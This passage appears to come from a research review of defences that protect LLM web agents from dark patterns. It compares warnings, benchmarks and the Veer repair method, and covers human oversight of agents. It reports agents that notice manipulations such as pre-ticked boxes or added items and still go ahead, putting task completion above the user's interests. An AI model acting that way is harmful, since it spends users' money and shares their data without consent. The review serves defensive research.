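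| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 74.7% | 62.7% | 46.1% |

The 28.6% benefit that the paper reports for the specific warning is a difference in percentage points. The warning prevented about 38% of the successes. The agents also completed more tasks, 58.3% on average compared with 23.4% without a warning. But a task counts as complete even if the order includes an unwanted extra, so not all of these outcomes are good.

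In this test, the researchers assumed a perfect detector instead of running one, and supplied the right warning from a set of prewritten texts. Each text describes a category of dark pattern but doesn't identify the element on the page. Even though every warning was correct, dark patterns succeeded in 46.1% of the tasks.

A working reviewer would do worse. When Cuvin and colleagues tested the same four models as detectors, the models identified the dark pattern in 68% of tasks on average. If a warning has its full average effect in those tasks and no effect in the rest, dark patterns would succeed in about

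$$74.7 - 0.68 \times 28.6 \approx 55\%$$

of tasks. This rough estimate assumes that the detector finds the pattern before the agent acts on it. It also assumes that false warnings do no harm, and that warnings help equally with the patterns a detector finds and the ones it misses.

The assumption about timing is probably too generous. If the agent passes the trap in a single step, it is better to use the detectors' average accuracy per step, 51%, which gives about 60%. That is barely better than the 62.7% from the general warning, which needs no second model.

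The wording of the specific warnings may explain why they worked best against urgency and social proof but, against misdirection, did worse than the general warning. An agent told to pick any other item can obey without working out whether a countdown or a popularity claim is true. For most kinds of misdirection, the agent was told only to avoid being misled by the design and to focus on its task, which doesn't help much if it has already misread a double negative.

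Warnings also helped relatively little with dark patterns that take several steps to avoid, even though the agent knew what kind of pattern it was facing.

### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* examined whether agents that recognise a dark pattern go on to avoid it. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and ran six agents on them. Four were general language models connected to a browser, and the other two were Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent. For each run, the researchers recorded whether the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether its actions avoided it.

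No agent mentioned the manipulation on more than six of the 16 sites. Agents that noticed something often did not correct it if doing so took an extra step. On a site with a pre-ticked box for sharing information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that the box was already ticked, and Claude 3.7 concluded that it had nothing to do. On another site, Claude 3.7 noted a duplicate item in the cart but went to the checkout anyway. The researchers conclude that the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user.

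These examples are not very strong evidence that agents ignore tricks they have understood, because an agent can detect that a box is ticked without recognising that the site ticked it to get the user's data. But the examples do suggest that a warning should include an instruction, such as "untick the information-sharing box before you continue". The description "the information-sharing box is ticked" only repeats what the agents had already detected.

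The agents also avoided many dark patterns without mentioning them. All six resisted the false urgency, social proof and shaming in this study, often by just taking the first or cheapest suitable item. A low dark pattern success rate can therefore come from an agent's habits, and those habits may not help on a site where the cheapest item is the trap. (The stated reasons may be incomplete, and Operator gave its reasons only after the task.)

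### TrickyArena and WebDecept

Researchers have since compared several defences on two benchmarks, TrickyArena and WebDecept, which count unwanted outcomes in different ways.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* introduced TrickyArena, a set of four purpose-built websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. Software records the agent's clicks and applies fixed rules to determine whether a dark pattern succeeded. For example, a dark pattern that puts a warranty in the cart succeeds if the agent checks out without removing it.

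The researchers ran six agents on 88 combinations of a task and one dark pattern, and the patterns succeeded 41% of the time. The agents that completed the most tasks were often the most easily deceived. The pattern succeeded in 72% of runs with Skyvern and 69% with BrowserUse, but in only 12% with the much less capable Agent-E. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which weaker agents failed the task but avoided the pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck or failed before reaching it. Safe task completion is therefore a better measure of a defence than dark pattern success alone.

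In a small test with two scenarios, they also added warnings to the agents' prompts. The most detailed warnings, which explained how to avoid the particular pattern on the site, reduced the dark pattern success rate by about 32%, to 43%.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, built WebDecept on an existing test shop. Each shopping task runs from finding a product to paying for it, and software alters the page at a chosen moment. It may put a donation in the cart, raise the total to 120% of the correct amount, or change where a link leads. The change to the link is visible in the accessibility tree but not in a screenshot.

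Shi and colleagues tested five agents with each of two safety prompts. The first said only that websites may not be trustworthy, and agents given it took the donation to the checkout in every run that reached the cart. The second told agents to check before paying that the cart held only what the user had asked for and that the total added up, and to stop if something was wrong. Agents given these rules took the donation to the checkout in 11% to 27% of runs that reached the cart, depending on the model.

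The rules could reduce task completion. GPT-5.1 completed 53% of the donation tasks with the first prompt and 9% with the second, mainly because it stopped. In some runs, though, it removed the donation and finished the purchase, which the rules had not told it to do. This was clearly the best outcome for the user, but Shi and colleagues are wary of the behaviour because an agent that prefers fixing things to stopping may miss a subtler problem, such as a changed price.

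The rules had much less effect on how agents handled prices. Even when explicitly told to check the total, agents accepted the inflated price in 75% to 100% of the runs that reached it. GPT-5.1 never objected to a 20% increase, but objected more often when the total was 50% or 100% too high.

### Several defences on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They used the 88 single-pattern cases from TrickyArena, 68 cases with two to four patterns at once, and all 315 combinations of task and scenario in WebDecept. Each pair in the table gives the dark pattern success rate, then the share of tasks the agent completed safely.

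| Defence | TrickyArena, one pattern | TrickyArena, several patterns | WebDecept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29.5% / 60.2% | 54.4% / 38.2% | 37.5% / 28.6% |
| General warning | 17.0% / 69.3% | 50.0% / 39.7% | 26.7% / 31.7% |
| Page warning | 27.3% / 62.5% | 47.1% / 42.6% | 12.4% / 29.5% |
| DUDE, second stage | 34.1% / 56.8% | 64.7% / 27.9% | 35.9% / 31.4% |
| SafePred | 28.4% / 63.6% | 55.9% / 36.8% | 38.1% / 38.7% |
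| VIGIL | 15.9% / 59.1% | 39.7% / 38.2% | 9.5% / 5.4% |
| Veer | 4.5% / 85.2% | 14.7% / 67.6% | 0.3% / 41.0% |

Yang and colleagues' own method, Veer, repairs the web state. They adapted the two warnings from DECEPTICON, but their page warning came from a model that had to assess the page on its own.

On single patterns, that page warning barely reduced the number of deceptive outcomes, from 26 to 24. Sixteen of the 24 involved cookies, terms of service or complicated settings. The general warning reduced the total number of deceptive outcomes to 15. Cuvin and colleagues found instead that specific warnings worked better than general ones, and the obvious explanation is that their specific warnings were always correct.

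On WebDecept, the page warning prevented most of the deceptive outcomes, but the agent completed 39 fewer tasks, and task success fell from 47.6% to 35.2%. Of those 39 tasks, 28 were in the two scenarios with a changed price or a fake page, for which the benchmark defines no safe way to finish. Without the warning, every purchase the agent completed in those scenarios was deceptive, so leaving those tasks unfinished was better. In the other five scenarios, completed tasks fell only from 113 to 102.

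DUDE's second stage is written guidance based on a reviewer's earlier mistakes. In this comparison, it increased deceptive outcomes in both TrickyArena settings, from 26 to 30 and from 37 to 44. These results are weak evidence about the complete system, which also includes a trained evaluator. Zhang and colleagues report that the two stages together reduced agents' susceptibility to deception by 53.8%.

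SafePred, which predicts an action's consequences in words, helped the agent finish more tasks in all three settings. It raised task success on WebDecept from 47.6% to 58.1% but barely changed how often the deception succeeded. Its advice seems to have made the agent better at completing purchases in general, including those with a donation attached.

VIGIL, a defence against prompt injection, cleans the content that the agent reads, guides the agent's planning and audits each proposed action. If it doesn't approve an action, the agent has to plan again. Of the rival defences, VIGIL allowed the fewest deceptive outcomes in all three settings. But on WebDecept, the agent completed only 32 of 315 tasks with VIGIL, 17 of them safely. With no defence, it completed 90 safely.

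Yang and colleagues adapted every rival method to the two benchmarks themselves, and developers usually know how to get the best results from their own system. All the methods had the same limit on ordinary steps, but Veer could use up to eight more browser actions for its checks and repairs. An agent that received a warning had to remove the warranty within the ordinary limit.

Veer's instructions also list consent, subscriptions, data sharing and add-ons as examples of outcomes to look for. These are close to what TrickyArena contains, so Veer might do worse on patterns its developers did not anticipate.

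### How Veer repairs the web state

Veer works as follows:

1. Veer reads the user's instruction and lists what it permits, $A_u$. Each permission must quote words from the instruction.
2. When the agent proposes an action $a_t$, Veer assembles the relevant web state, $S_t$, from the current page and from facts it has kept from earlier pages.
3. A language model, $\mathcal{P}$, predicts the consequence of the action, $\hat{c}_t$, and gives a verdict, $y_t$, which is authorised, unauthorised or uncertain:

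$$(\hat{c}_t, y_t) = \mathcal{P}(a_t, S_t, A_u)$$

4. If the verdict is authorised, the action goes ahead. If it is uncertain, Veer looks for more evidence and judges again, and it withholds the action if the doubt remains.
5. If the verdict is unauthorised, Veer writes down an objective with three parts, $(R_t, S_t^{\star}, P_t)$. $R_t$ is the state that causes the problem, $S_t^{\star}$ is the state to reach and $P_t$ is whatever the repair must leave alone. For the kettle, these would be the warranty in the cart, a cart without the warranty, and the kettle.
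6. Veer plans all the corrective clicks before it makes any of them. For each click it records the expected result and any earlier clicks that must succeed first.
7. It carries out the clicks one at a time and checks the page after each. If a click doesn't have the expected result, Veer drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one with the same objective.
8. When the problem is gone and the kettle is still in the cart, the agent takes over again and continues from the corrected page.

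Veer plans first because it has no copy of the site to test actions on, and a trial click could change the user's real cart or settings. To plan, it uses a language model to list the expected results rather than simulating the website.

In one test, a user wanted a laptop's description, and the agent was about to accept cookies that the task did not require. Veer planned a single click to open the cookie options. The click worked, but the consent question was still unresolved. A system that checked only whether its click had worked would have stopped there, but Veer made a second plan and declined the cookies. The agent then found the description and wrote it down.

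Most repairs were simpler than this. Veer made repairs in 21 of the 88 single-pattern tasks. Its plans contained only one action in 15 of these tasks and four in the other six. Of the 42 corrective actions it carried out, 32 switched something off or declined it.

### Repairing compared with blocking

Veer's advantage was largest on TrickyArena. With a single pattern, the agent safely completed 85.2% of tasks, compared with 69.3% for the next best method. With several patterns at once, the figures were 67.6% and 42.6%.

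On WebDecept, the agent safely completed about as many tasks with Veer (129) as with SafePred (122), but the deception succeeded in only one case with Veer and in 120 with SafePred. Both completion totals are low partly because 90 of the 315 cases have no defined safe ending, and partly because the agent made mistakes that Veer does not help with, such as failing to find the right product.

The researchers repeated the tests with a second agent and a second model. Safe completion rose by 4.8 to 29.4 percentage points in all 12 combinations of agent, model and test set.

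They also removed parts of Veer to find out which ones mattered, using the 88 single-pattern tasks:

| Version | Dark pattern success | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full Veer | 4.5% | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| Plans one corrective action at a time | 6.8% | 85.2% | 80.7% |
| No memory of earlier pages | 5.7% | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| Only one corrective action per intervention | 14.8% | 68.2% | 61.4% |
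| Blocks without repairing | 11.4% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| No defence | 29.5% | 80.7% | 60.2% |

When Veer only blocked, the agent safely completed 50.0% of tasks, fewer than with no defence. Blocking prevented most of the deceptive outcomes, but in 34 tasks the agent was neither deceived nor able to finish, compared with nine for full Veer. Users who have to finish these tasks by hand may soon turn the reviewer off.

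The memory of earlier pages mattered much less than the repairs. Planning the whole repair in advance raised safe completion by four tasks out of 88, or less than five percentage points.

The 35-point gap between repairing and blocking probably overstates what the repairs achieved. The blocking version safely completed 31 fewer tasks than full Veer, although full Veer had made repairs in only 21. Limiting Veer to one corrective action reduced safe completions by 21, although only six tasks had involved a longer plan. Each task was run only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. Even if the repairs added only 21 safe completions, that would still be a gain of 24 percentage points.

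Some problems cannot be repaired. Veer can use only the site's own controls, so it cannot correct a price that the shop has raised or remove a charge that has no "remove" button. It also cannot act on anything that leaves no trace on the page, and it has nothing to switch off if a false "most popular" label has influenced the agent's choice of kettle. Stopping is the sensible response to the raised price and the charge that can't be removed. It is also sensible in cases of misuse, because there is no safe version of the task to return to.

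Veer failed four times on single patterns. Three of these failures came from a pattern called "confusion" on the news site, which succeeded every time against every defence. The fourth was in the shop.

Yang and colleagues don't report Veer's running time or token use, although it calls a language model before each action and makes more calls when it intervenes. They also don't measure how often Veer makes repairs the user didn't want. Neither benchmark appears to include a user who wants the preselected extra, so a method that removed every extra it found would lose no points.

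### Asking the user

Only the user knows whether they want the warranty, so asking them seems natural when the request leaves it open. The second half of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* studied how well people protect themselves when they oversee an agent.

The researchers recruited 22 people and reused the 16 websites. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. One panel showed the agent's written plan and another showed its actions on the page. Participants could pause the recording. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants the study was about dark patterns.

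People avoided more of the patterns when they watched the agent. The unweighted average of the 16 avoidance rates rose from 72% to about 85%. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the published rates improved in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two.

Much of the success may be due to Operator. In the first half of the study, with nobody watching, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five best test whether asking the user helps, because the outcome depended on the user's answer. The table shows how often people avoided these five patterns.

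| Dark pattern | Working alone | Watching Operator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preselected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

If the recordings matched Operator's earlier runs, people made the safe choice a little more than half the time when the agent left the decision to them. They did well when the problem was a visible box and badly when it was buried in the terms or looked like normal practice. One participant explained that some websites require an account before you can post. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the decline for forced registration could be due to one or two people.

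People often avoided a pattern without recognising it. They stopped the recording because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping protects the user but, like blocking, leaves the task undone.

Participants were also less likely to notice manipulation when they watched the agent. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several admitted they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and one said they had not seen the others. Eight described switching between the two panels and often missing actions. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

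The participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to make decisions about money themselves. They also wanted it to pause when several products fitted the request, which Operator did not do. The researchers recommend that a request for approval show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found. They also suggest highlighting these on the page itself, so that the user doesn't have to follow two panels.

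This study tested supervision in general, without a reviewer. Nobody told the participants what to look for, they could not correct the agent's course, and no real money was at stake. If a reviewer detected the warranty, the user could see a message that the cart contains an $8 warranty they did not request, with options to keep or remove it. This choice is much easier than answering "Do you approve this purchase?" The user's answer would also determine the repair, so a method like Veer would not have to predict it.

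No one has yet tested whether people would answer such questions carefully. If a question appeared for every preselected box, shoppers might start approving them out of habit, as Anthropic suggests can happen with Claude Code's permission prompts.
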